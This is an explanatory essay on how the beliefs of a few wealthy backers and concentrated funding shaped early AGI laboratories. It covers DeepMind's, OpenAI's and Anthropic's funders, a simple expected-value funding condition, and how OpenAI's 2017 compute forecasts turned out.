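# How elite beliefs and funding concentration shape the development of advanced AI

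## Why does it matter what a few wealthy people believe about AI?

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems cost more than universities, small companies and individual researchers can afford, so they get built only if one of the few people or institutions with enough money agrees to fund them. These funders' beliefs about AI, right or wrong, therefore affect which systems companies build and when. A backer is a person, company, fund or state whose money a project needs to go ahead. A conviction is a belief about AI that its holder spends money on. Funding concentration is the degree to which the money comes from few sources.

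### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, traces his definition to writing on international security. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, arrived at the same phrase independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote.

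Definitions of AGI still differ, even within one laboratory. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers only to systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI able to create $100 billion in profits, according to a press report cited by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. A very good business could pass that profit test without coming near the charter's definition, so people who fund AGI may be paying for different things depending on which definition is used.

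Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. OpenAI has talked about something grander still, a system more intelligent than all humans put together, as Fortune (2024) reported. Google DeepMind published a scale in 2023 that compares AI with skilled people. A system that beats half of them counts as "competent AGI", and one that beats all of them counts as superintelligent, as Benjamin Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*

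A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Because capability is hard to rank, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) instead uses training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model, and counts a model as frontier if it was in the top ten when it was released. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gives a figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in May 2020. That is 3,640 days of work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second, or roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose many such details about their largest models. Outsiders can still estimate compute from the hardware and how heavily a company ran it, or by counting arithmetic operations, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index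 Report 2026* explains.

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that larger networks trained with more compute and data keep gaining general abilities without fundamentally new ideas. In Gwern's strong form of the hypothesis, once researchers have a design that works at any size, more sophisticated behavior emerges as they train bigger versions of it. In the weak form, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind in 2020, researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, though they can then scale up each piece. The difference matters to funders because money is the main thing missing if the strong form is true, but pays for a search that may take decades if only the weak form is true.

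Many researchers have doubted the strong form of the scaling hypothesis. The AI Now Institute reports that in a survey of nearly five hundred researchers, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Good human-written text may also run short, between 2026 and 2032 according to projections cited by Stanford HAI. Stanford HAI also notes that a small model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, matches the far larger Grok 4 on several benchmarks thanks to carefully chosen data. None of this refutes the hypothesis, which concerns what scale can do and not whether anything else helps. But backers who funded scaling in those years often did so against the balance of expert opinion.

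### Why cost turns belief into a gate

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network that changed the field, on two graphics cards sold for video games. They had to believe in the idea themselves, but they did not have to convince a billionaire, and if they had given up, another group with two graphics cards could have tried.

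Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training a frontier model grew about 2.4 times a year between 2016 and the end of 2023. Their figures understate how much money a backer needs at the start. They estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $40 million to train, but this amortized cost includes only the value the chips lost during the training run, plus the energy. Buying the chips and the machinery around them cost an estimated $800 million.

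Failed attempts and experiments add to the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only some $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. Spending has since grown quickly. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

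Universities have almost stopped producing notable AI models. Stanford HAI counts 87 from industry in 2025 and one from academia. Its list is hand-picked and not exhaustive, but a gap that wide does not depend on exactly which models count as notable.

Funding is hardest to get for whoever goes first. As Epoch AI points out, most of the money goes into finding out what works, so a competitor who can learn that from the leader may reproduce the result for a fraction of the original price. A backer's belief therefore matters most when nobody has yet shown that the result is possible.

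### A simple funding condition

Suppose a backer with wealth *W* is considering a project that costs *C*. The backer thinks the project will succeed with probability *p*, that success would be worth *V*, and that failure would be worth nothing. A risk-neutral backer, meaning one who cares only about the average outcome, expects to receive *pV* and to spend *C*. Such a backer pays if

*pV* > *C* and *C* ≤ *W*.

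Dividing the first part by *V* shows that the backer pays when *p* is greater than the threshold *C*/*V*. If a project costs $10 billion, which was also an early estimate of OpenAI's, and the backer believes success would be worth $1 trillion, the threshold is 1%. A backer who puts the chance of success at 0.5% expects only $5 billion back and refuses. If the same backer puts the chance at 5%, the expected return is $50 billion, and the backer agrees.

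Both of these people expect the project to fail. One thinks failure is 99.5% likely and the other 95%, so if it does fail, neither will have learned much about which of them was right. It also does not take much to move the first person to the second person's estimate. By Bayes' rule, raising an estimate of the chance of success from 0.5% to 5% requires evidence about ten times as likely to appear if the project would work as if it would not. A striking demonstration might be that strong, but a persuasive dinner companion might also change the person's mind with arguments that only seem that strong.

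The condition involves three beliefs, the first of which is about what the project costs. Overestimating the cost can stop a project by raising the threshold or by putting *C* beyond anyone's *W*. Whether a cost seems high also depends on what people are used to spending. GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, which Gwern noted was extraordinary for machine learning but trivial for a government.

The second belief, *p*, is about whether the project can work. Sutskever, who went on to co-found OpenAI, thought a lack of this belief had held back neural networks generally. Gwern quotes him as saying that the ideas already existed, but the field had needed data, compute, and "conviction" that the combination would succeed.

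The third belief is about whether AGI is good to build, and it affects *V*. Backers may count profit, cures for diseases, national power or the survival of humanity. Someone who expects a catastrophe can make *V* negative, and then no probability of success is high enough to justify backing AGI. People can also hold a mixed view. In its charter, OpenAI promises benefits for all of humanity and, a few lines later, expresses concern about a race that leaves no time for safety.

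### What the condition leaves out

Few people are risk-neutral when betting half their fortune. Economists often model caution by assuming that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person. On that assumption, someone with $20 billion should demand a 15% chance of success before paying for the project in the example, while someone with $200 billion should demand slightly under 3%. Concentrated wealth therefore lets its owner act on a weaker belief, in addition to satisfying the requirement that *C* not exceed *W*.

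The condition leaves out harm to others. Suppose success would bring the backer $1 trillion and cost everyone else $2 trillion. At *p* = 5%, the backer expects a net gain of $40 billion, while other people expect to lose $100 billion and have no say in the decision. Law can make a company take some of that loss into account. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and against a stated public purpose. The people running the company still decide how much weight each gets.

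Rivals can make it costly for a backer to refuse. The simple condition assumes that a backer who says no keeps the $10 billion and is otherwise no worse off. If refusing instead means an expected loss of $6 billion to a competitor, the threshold in the example drops from 1% to 0.4%, and the skeptic at 0.5% now pays. This kind of reasoning occurs in practice. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes at length about AI, reads the company's filing as a claim that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI comes to improve itself, and he puts this at the core of its business plan. Rivals can also discourage a backer, since cheap imitation lowers *V* for whoever paid to go first.

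Backers also rarely pay all at once. Suppose the first $100 million buys a trial that always looks promising if the project would work, and looks promising one time in twenty if it would not. A skeptic who gives the project a 0.5% chance of working should raise that to about 9% after a promising trial and pay the remaining $9.9 billion. If the trial disappoints, the skeptic pays nothing more. Averaged over both cases, the arrangement is worth about $4.4 billion to someone who would have refused to fund the whole project outright. Staged funding can therefore substitute for persuasion, provided that small trials help predict whether the large project will work, as the scaling hypothesis implies.

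Status is harder to measure in money. A backer may want to be remembered as the person who paid for AGI, or simply to be among the people involved. If *V* includes these rewards, almost any payment satisfies the condition, so the condition explains very little.

### Four kinds of backer

Private patrons spend their own money and need nobody's permission, so a single change of mind can be enough. Their limit is *W*.

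Corporate leaders with voting control can spend much larger sums of company money with nearly the same freedom. Meta, which owns Facebook, has one class of shares with ten votes each and another with one. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds more than 61% of the votes, according to a shareholder resolution in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Meta's own annual filing lists his majority control among the risks to investors, in a passage quoted by ICCR (2026), a coalition of activist shareholders. Musk held 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX, which had bought xAI, when it filed to go public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

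Anthropic says a company owned by its seven founders will hold 50.1% of Anthropic's general votes through a share with no economic rights, while a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic anyway, because they and employees can together overrule the trust.

Investment funds spread other people's money across many companies, which makes them closer to risk-neutral on any single bet than a patron is. But they generally need a return that their own investors can collect, so they are less able to make bets whose *V* is measured in benefits to humanity.

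States have the most to spend, and they have military and political reasons to spend it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration put a billion dollars into the Strategic Computing Initiative, which sought general advances in AI. The program drew on hopes of new weapons and anxiety about Japan, and the AI Now Institute calls it a universally acknowledged failure. Quartz reports that Chinese government funds have put an estimated $184 billion into the country's AI firms since 2000.

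### How anyone can tell what backers believe

Backers' convictions can only be inferred from what they spend, what they write in private and what they tell the public.

Spending is the hardest evidence of belief to fake, but it doesn't show exactly what a backer believed. A $10 billion payment suggests that the backer thought *pV* was above $10 billion. It doesn't show whether the backer saw a 1% chance of something worth $1 trillion or a 50% chance of an ordinary product worth a little over $20 billion, and fear of a rival could produce the same payment. Promises to spend are weaker evidence than payments, and harder to add up. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) lists $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases from Anthropic's filing, whereas Mowshowitz puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

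Private letters and emails can contain reasons, which payments never do, and the people who wrote them were usually not writing for the press. But they were often trying to get something. A founder's letter to a possible patron is meant to win support, so it is better evidence of what the founder thought would persuade the patron than of what either of them believed. When letters become public through a lawsuit, the two sides have also helped choose which ones are released.

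Public statements deserve the most suspicion, though not all to the same degree. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of imminent AGI serves as a pitch to investors, and that warnings of catastrophe strengthen the pitch by making the technology sound all-powerful. That is a fair reason to discount such talk, but people who benefit from being believed may still be sincere. In a January 2026 results announcement, Zuckerberg told investors that he looked forward to "advancing personal superintelligence" (Meta, 2026). He may have meant it and also wanted the share price to rise.

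Filings with securities regulators are somewhat better, because a company can be sued over false statements or important omissions, but they still leave things out. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that a shareholder group complained that SpaceX's filing did not mention the departure of xAI's co-founders after the merger. In Anthropic's filing, Mowshowitz found only a brief mention of existential risk, and thought the company was playing down the danger to sound normal to investors.

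Statements also change over time. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes how the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the 2018 charter did. The two texts alone don't show whether Altman's beliefs changed or only his audience did.

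## Who paid for the first AGI laboratories, and what did they believe?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all began with money from a few rich individuals, several of whom feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Google, Microsoft and Amazon later put in much larger sums, mostly for other reasons.

### DeepMind, 2010 to 2014

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman wanted to build AGI, but few investors cared about AI of any kind. Some of the people who did care met at the Singularity Summit, a conference of the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on the dangers of superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, had co-founded the institute, and Peter Thiel, an investor who had co-founded PayPal, was one of its donors. Legg took Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced the pair to Thiel, according to millicosm's *Book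 Review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind.

Hassabis spent a year preparing for his meeting with Thiel. He knew that Thiel loved chess, and he had once been the world's second-best player under 14. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews, reports that Thiel and his venture firm agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million). The LessWrong *Book review*, another review of Mallaby's book, reports that Thiel liked DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet. He does not seem to have invested out of fear. According to the same review, by late 2012 he would invest no more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer reasonably finds it bizarre to have considered DeepMind too mainstream in 2012.

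Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, invested out of fear. He had doubted that AI was dangerous until a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). He became an early funder of DeepMind and joined its board. His fund invested after the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company.

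Hassabis reached Elon Musk about two years after he reached Thiel, through a conference that Thiel's fund organized. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk explained that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that it would, unless superintelligent machines followed the colonists. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested to be closer to the technology. Metz and colleagues give no figure for his stake.

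DeepMind's founders had meant to stay independent, which Hassabis thought was the best way to keep the technology safe. Then, in late 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and his two AlexNet co-authors auctioned their services to the large technology companies. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, had first offered $12 million, and the three stopped the bidding at $44 million because they wanted to work for Google. Hassabis decided that DeepMind could not compete for researchers at such prices and would have to sell.

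Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million, of which Hassabis received $136 million, according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*. The founders had insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered more money, but Mark Zuckerberg would not accept those terms. Musk also bid and lost. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute, and he thought Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality. By then Hassabis seems to have cared about compute at least as much as independence.

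### The quarrel between Musk and Page

At his birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015, Musk argued about where AI would lead with his friend Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page expected people to merge with intelligent machines, and said that different kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. Musk said this would end humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favors humans over digital life, and Musk later called the insult the last straw. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, report that Musk and Page stopped speaking soon afterward.

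A few weeks later, Musk had dinner with Sam Altman, who then ran a startup incubator, and several researchers. The dinner led to the founding of OpenAI before the end of the year. Meanwhile, on August 14, Musk hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX. Hassabis felt betrayed when he found out that Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans there and then backed a competitor.

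Fear of AI is only one explanation for why Musk funded OpenAI. Metz and colleagues write that he was also angry at having lost DeepMind. Mallaby more harshly suggests that Musk wanted nobody to build AI if he could not. Musk testified in 2026 that he had wanted a nonprofit because he worried about safety and about companies like Google controlling the technology (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026). All of these motives would have led him to fund a rival to Google, so we can't tell from that decision alone which of them he had. His later conduct is evidence against the idea that the worries he described were his only motive. He founded xAI as a for-profit company in 2023, and he agreed on the witness stand that this created some safety risk.

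### OpenAI's billion dollars

OpenAI announced $1 billion in funding commitments when it launched in December 2015. Altman had texted Musk that year to ask for $30 million over five years, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise only $100 million in total. In an email quoted by Metz and Ghaffary (2024) in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, Musk told them that figure would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

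OpenAI (2024) says its nonprofit received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. According to TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI funding controversy*, tax filings show $133.2 million in donations through 2021 and none from YC Research, one of the donors named at the launch. Musk claimed in 2023 to have given $100 million. Three years later, he said under oath that he had given $38 million "in strict monetary terms", and that his reputation and ideas should also count. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, dates those payments from December 2015 to May 2017.

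These figures are consistent. If Musk gave $38 million, others gave about $95 million, and the nonprofit received roughly 13% of the funding it had announced. Musk gave far less than he had promised, though more than Altman first asked for. OpenAI says he withheld money while trying to win control of the organization, but Musk says he had lost confidence in its leaders. The courts have not settled the dispute, because the jury that rejected his claims in May 2026 did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

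Hoffman paid for salaries and operations when Musk stopped. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* reports Altman's testimony that OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million. The major donors included Hoffman's foundation, Amazon's cloud business, the video game executive Gabe Newell and Alameda Research, the trading firm of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. It is unclear whether Tallinn donated. OpenAI listed him among its new donors when it announced that Musk was leaving the board, but Semafor reports that he offered to pay for safety research and in the end gave nothing.

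### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

The clearest explanation of why people worried about AI would fund an AGI laboratory comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. This grant and Musk's donations make up about half of what OpenAI's nonprofit received through 2021.

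Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of its 2017 grant to OpenAI to come from the partnership rather than the money (*OpenAI — General Support*, 2017). The foundation's director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work. The foundation reasoned that its work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, and that a frontier laboratory would then probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It therefore gave OpenAI eight times as much as it gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. MIRI received $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017).

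Open Philanthropy had not always agreed with OpenAI, which at first stressed spreading AI as widely as possible. The foundation thought this might be dangerous if some breakthroughs needed to stay secret. The foundation also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These personal ties don't prove favoritism, but Open Philanthropy relied largely on the views of its technical advisers, including these two OpenAI researchers, when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two most important laboratories.

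### Anthropic and the FTX stake

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, after OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit. Dario Amodei thought the deal was making the laboratory too commercial. Five people told Metz and colleagues that Amodei and several coworkers asked the board to remove Altman. They left when that failed, and in 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic.

Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard Amodei was leaving. Tallinn led Anthropic's first announced funding round, a Series A of $124 million, which Anthropic said would pay for research into making large models more reliable and easier to interpret. Moskovitz also invested, so money from his fortune had now gone to two competing laboratories. Other investors included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

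Bankman-Fried led the second round, and two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, according to Anthropic. He followed effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for the ways of doing the most good. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao describes how the philosopher William MacAskill persuaded him over lunch that he could do more good by getting rich and giving the money away. The movement considers rogue AI one of the gravest risks to humanity, so alarm about it is a plausible motive for his investment, though this is a guess.

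Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested $500 million in Anthropic when the company was worth $3.4 billion, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. In early 2024, the people winding up FTX agreed to sell about two-thirds of its stake, by then 8% of Anthropic, for $884 million, according to BTW Media's *FTX to sell majority of stake in Anthropic for US$884 million*. At that price, the whole stake was worth about $1.3 billion, well below the $2 billion or more that Axios had thought possible.

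A company associated with Mubadala, a state investment fund of Abu Dhabi, bought more than half of the shares in that sale, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. Jane Street, a trading firm, and funds managed by Fidelity also bought shares. The new owners had no obligation to share Bankman-Fried's beliefs about AI risk. By then Anthropic also had large corporate backers. Google had invested $300 million by April 2023, and later that year Anthropic accepted $4 billion from Amazon and another $2 billion from Google.

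### Backers with other motives

Page paid for DeepMind and thought Musk's fears about AI were foolish. He had seen its software play Atari games, and more AI like it fit his vision of the future. The LessWrong *Book review* suggests that Musk may have helped the sale along by boasting to Page about his own investment in DeepMind. Microsoft wanted a new way to build AI into its cloud computing business.

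Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, put $50 million into OpenAI after its break with Musk. The investment was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years, and he sent his own investors a letter apologizing for how foolhardy it looked. In *'He wanted to be CEO'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Khosla says his main concern was China. Baidu had opened an office near Google's headquarters and was hiring engineers there, and he wanted a second strong AI effort in the West. He gave this account years later, after the investment had made him a fortune, so it may be tidier than his thinking was at the time. The letter is better evidence of that thinking, since venture capitalists seldom tell their investors in advance that a deal looks foolish.

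Curiosity was a more visible motive among researchers than among the people who funded them. Hassabis thinks of himself as a pure scientist and disliked spending time raising money. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Hinton why he kept working on AI if he expected governments to use it to terrorize people, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Scientists like these may have cared less about a backer's reasons than about being left alone to do research.

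In each case the later corporate money was far larger. Google bought DeepMind for nearly 300 times what Thiel had first invested in it. Microsoft's $1 billion was more than seven times all the donations to OpenAI's nonprofit through 2021. The $6 billion that Amazon and Google put into Anthropic in late 2023 was nearly ten times its first round and FTX's investment combined. People who feared AI supplied only a small share of the money, but they supplied it early, when few others were offering.

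### Why people who feared AI paid for it

One argument was that somebody would build AGI anyway, so it should be somebody careful. DeepMind's founders believed that understanding the risks put them in a special position to protect the world, and Musk wanted a counterweight to Google. Tallinn, who has invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups, says he aims to "displace money that doesn't care".

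Open Philanthropy wanted a say in how leading AI companies developed the technology. It also thought safety research would depend on those companies, because they employed many of the best researchers and could make the subject respectable. Anthropic's founders made the more practical argument that some problems appear only in large models, which people can't study unless somebody has paid to train them.

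These arguments depend on what would have happened without the backer. Let *E* be the effect on the world's safety if a laboratory exists with an indifferent owner, and *I* the improvement from having a concerned backer instead. Let *f* be the chance that the founders would have found the money elsewhere. The backer is responsible for the laboratory's existence only to the extent that nobody else would have paid, so the expected effect of the investment is

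(1 − *f*)*E* + *I*.

Suppose that the laboratory by itself does 10 units of harm by speeding up a race, and that a concerned backer reduces that harm by 4 units. The same investment then does 3 units of good on balance if *f* is 90%, but 4 units of harm if *f* is 20%.

DeepMind in 2010 seems to have had a low *f*, since hardly anyone wanted to fund AGI. OpenAI after Musk's departure is less clear. Khosla says that "there was no other source" of money, but Microsoft soon provided a billion dollars. Tallinn thinks *f* was high for Anthropic, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money and ordinary venture capitalists would have funded the company from the start if he had refused. He adds that he spends what he earns from AI companies on safety, and that the world needs this spending most if AI advances quickly. He acknowledges, however, that he can't spend shares until he can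 sell them.

If *f* was high, the case for investing depends almost entirely on *I*, about which Tallinn has become much less hopeful. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018), he said that things had gone really well with one exception, and he was pleased that people could now talk about AI safety in public without being ostracized. By April 2023 he was telling Semafor that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, had organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded had not signed it. Anthropic replied that its policy is not to sign petitions.

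Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious laboratory he had seen, but he was not sure that it, or anyone, should be building such systems. He had worried from the start that another competitor might speed everyone up, which is why he called creating Anthropic "proliferation". By 2023 he wanted governments to cap the compute that companies may use to train a model. In a 2026 interview on the Manifold podcast, he warned that AI may soon be able to maintain and improve itself without human help.

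Others who made the same choice have been less gloomy. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction in building AI to gain its benefits while working to limit its harms. Karnofsky has conceded that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he has defended the grant to OpenAI as a way to help with its governance at a crucial time.

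### Did the warnings advertise AI?

Critics such as the AI Now Institute argue that warnings about AI helped to sell it. DeepMind's early history gives this argument some support. Tallinn invested after Yudkowsky had convinced him that AI was dangerous. Musk invested after Hassabis told him that AI could follow humanity to Mars. Thiel met Hassabis through Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about the kind of AI Hassabis wanted to build.

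None of this shows that anyone issued warnings to raise money. Hassabis certainly planned how to win Thiel over, but he used chess to do it. His remark about Mars may have been calculated or just a good answer over lunch. Yudkowsky's case is easier to judge, because he had no laboratory of his own to promote. A warning can attract funders whatever the speaker intends, since anyone who believes that AI could destroy the world must also believe that it could be enormously powerful. In terms of the funding condition, a sincere warning can raise a listener's *p*, the probability that the project will work. The listener then has to decide whether *V*, the value of success, is negative. Tallinn and Musk concluded that this depended on who was in charge, and they provided funding.

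The importance of the warnings can be exaggerated. Baidu and Google bid tens of millions of dollars for Hinton's team because its network could recognize objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. Page had seen the Atari demonstration. These buyers had far more money than Tallinn, and they could see that AI was powerful without hearing it from a philosopher.

The warnings also brought in money for AI safety research. According to estimates in *Gods and Demons*, funding for such work connected with effective altruism rose above $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. In Hao's account, the safety effort and the race overlapped. The movement's online forums encouraged people to take jobs at the large laboratories to influence them from within, and the new recruits filled positions at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

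## How did OpenAI's founders persuade backers that AGI was possible but would cost billions?

In 2015, OpenAI's founders asked backers for money to hire researchers. By summer 2017, they were telling backers that AGI depended on buying enough computers, and that the hardware might cost up to $10 billion. This argument made AGI seem more achievable, but unlikely to come from OpenAI, a nonprofit that relied on donations. Musk concluded that OpenAI was unlikely to succeed and left. The founders then offered investors a share of the profits, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

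### Two selective sets of documents

Much of what outsiders know about these talks comes from emails that the two sides of a lawsuit chose to release. OpenAI (2024) published some to show that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. Musk's lawyers filed others, which they selected to support his claims, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accuses Musk of cherry-picking from Greg Brockman's private journal.

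The trial in spring 2026 added many more documents, which The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) catalogs. Some fill gaps left by redactions. In December 2018 Musk wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI blacked out. The Tech Emails Files, an online collection of trial documents, gives the name as Demis, meaning Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Several of the most important emails appear in both sides' releases, so there is little doubt about their wording, but exchanges that embarrassed both sides could still be private.

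### From salaries to computers

Altman first argued that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. He wrote this to Musk in May 2015 and asked whether his startup incubator should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI".

Musk needed little convincing that AGI was possible. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind's chance of building it would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. Backers seldom put such a number in writing. Because DeepMind was a rival, a backer who believed the estimate had more to lose by not funding OpenAI. Musk added that he thought it far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, so his estimate may have been too high.

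Ilya Sutskever answered him the same day and was more cautious. He wrote that OpenAI could not build AGI yet because it lacked key ideas, and those came from top people. He thought massive computer clusters were well worth having but would "play a less important role".

The budget reflected this view. That month Altman told Musk that he needed more money than he had planned, because of salaries in the field and how fast Musk wanted to grow. According to The Verge, Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, with $10 million a year from Altman and $5 million from others. The total, $105 million, was close to the founders' original target. Computing was a smaller expense, partly because Microsoft soon agreed to supply $60 million worth of it for $10 million.

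Sutskever had changed his mind by June 2017. He told Musk in an update that a big cluster had once let a lab run many experiments at the same time, which was not much of an advantage, so universities could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to use hundreds of processors for a single experiment, which could then be 100 times larger without taking longer. He thought 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that a lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete.

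OpenAI's software for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other, played better as the researchers added computers, even in a simplified one-on-one version. Sutskever asked for ten times as many graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train neural networks, within two months. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the least expensive way to make sure computing power was not a constraint.

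### The $10 billion estimate

A month later, on July 12, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a longer argument. He wrote that decades of failure by clever researchers, which people take as a sign that a problem is hard, might be weak evidence of whether AGI was possible. Neural networks were an old idea that had begun to work once computers were fast enough. He also observed that breakthroughs tended to come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of anything slower. Faster hardware therefore brought new breakthroughs within reach.

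Sutskever still listed several missing ideas, such as how a system could apply what it had learned in one area to another. He expected researchers with enough hardware to find them, just as physicists with a big enough particle accelerator would work out the laws of the universe. This is the weakest step in the argument, because his examples were ideas that had succeeded when hardware improved, and they left out ideas that failed anyway. Physicists have also built bigger accelerators without finding everything they hoped for.

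He asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, at a cost of at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Spending would have to grow exponentially after that, but he had "reason to believe" that AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion in hardware. That upper limit is more than 800 times the most he expected the requested purchase to cost. OpenAI blacked out parts of the published email, and the rest contains no calculation behind the $10 billion figure.

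The request was still well designed, because Musk could approve $12 million without accepting the $10 billion estimate, and Sutskever promised that the need for money would grow with the results. On August 11, OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota. Musk wrote that night that the win was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

### How the 2017 forecasts turned out

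Sutskever's June and July emails contain forecasts specific enough to check. One mentions the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in written conversation.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI masters one-on-one Dota | July 2017 | Right, but a month late |
| OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) | August 2017 | Wrong, and still unsolved |
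| A robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or rotates balls in its palm | December 2017 | Wrong; Altman still described these as future demonstrations a year later |
| Robotics is completely solved | July 2020 | Wrong, and still unsolved in 2026 |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Right, but about six years late |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | Right, but about five years late |
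| Convincing chatbots exist, though none passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Roughly right; GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022 |
| Deep learning hardware gets ten times faster every year | 2021–2022 | Wrong by a huge margin |
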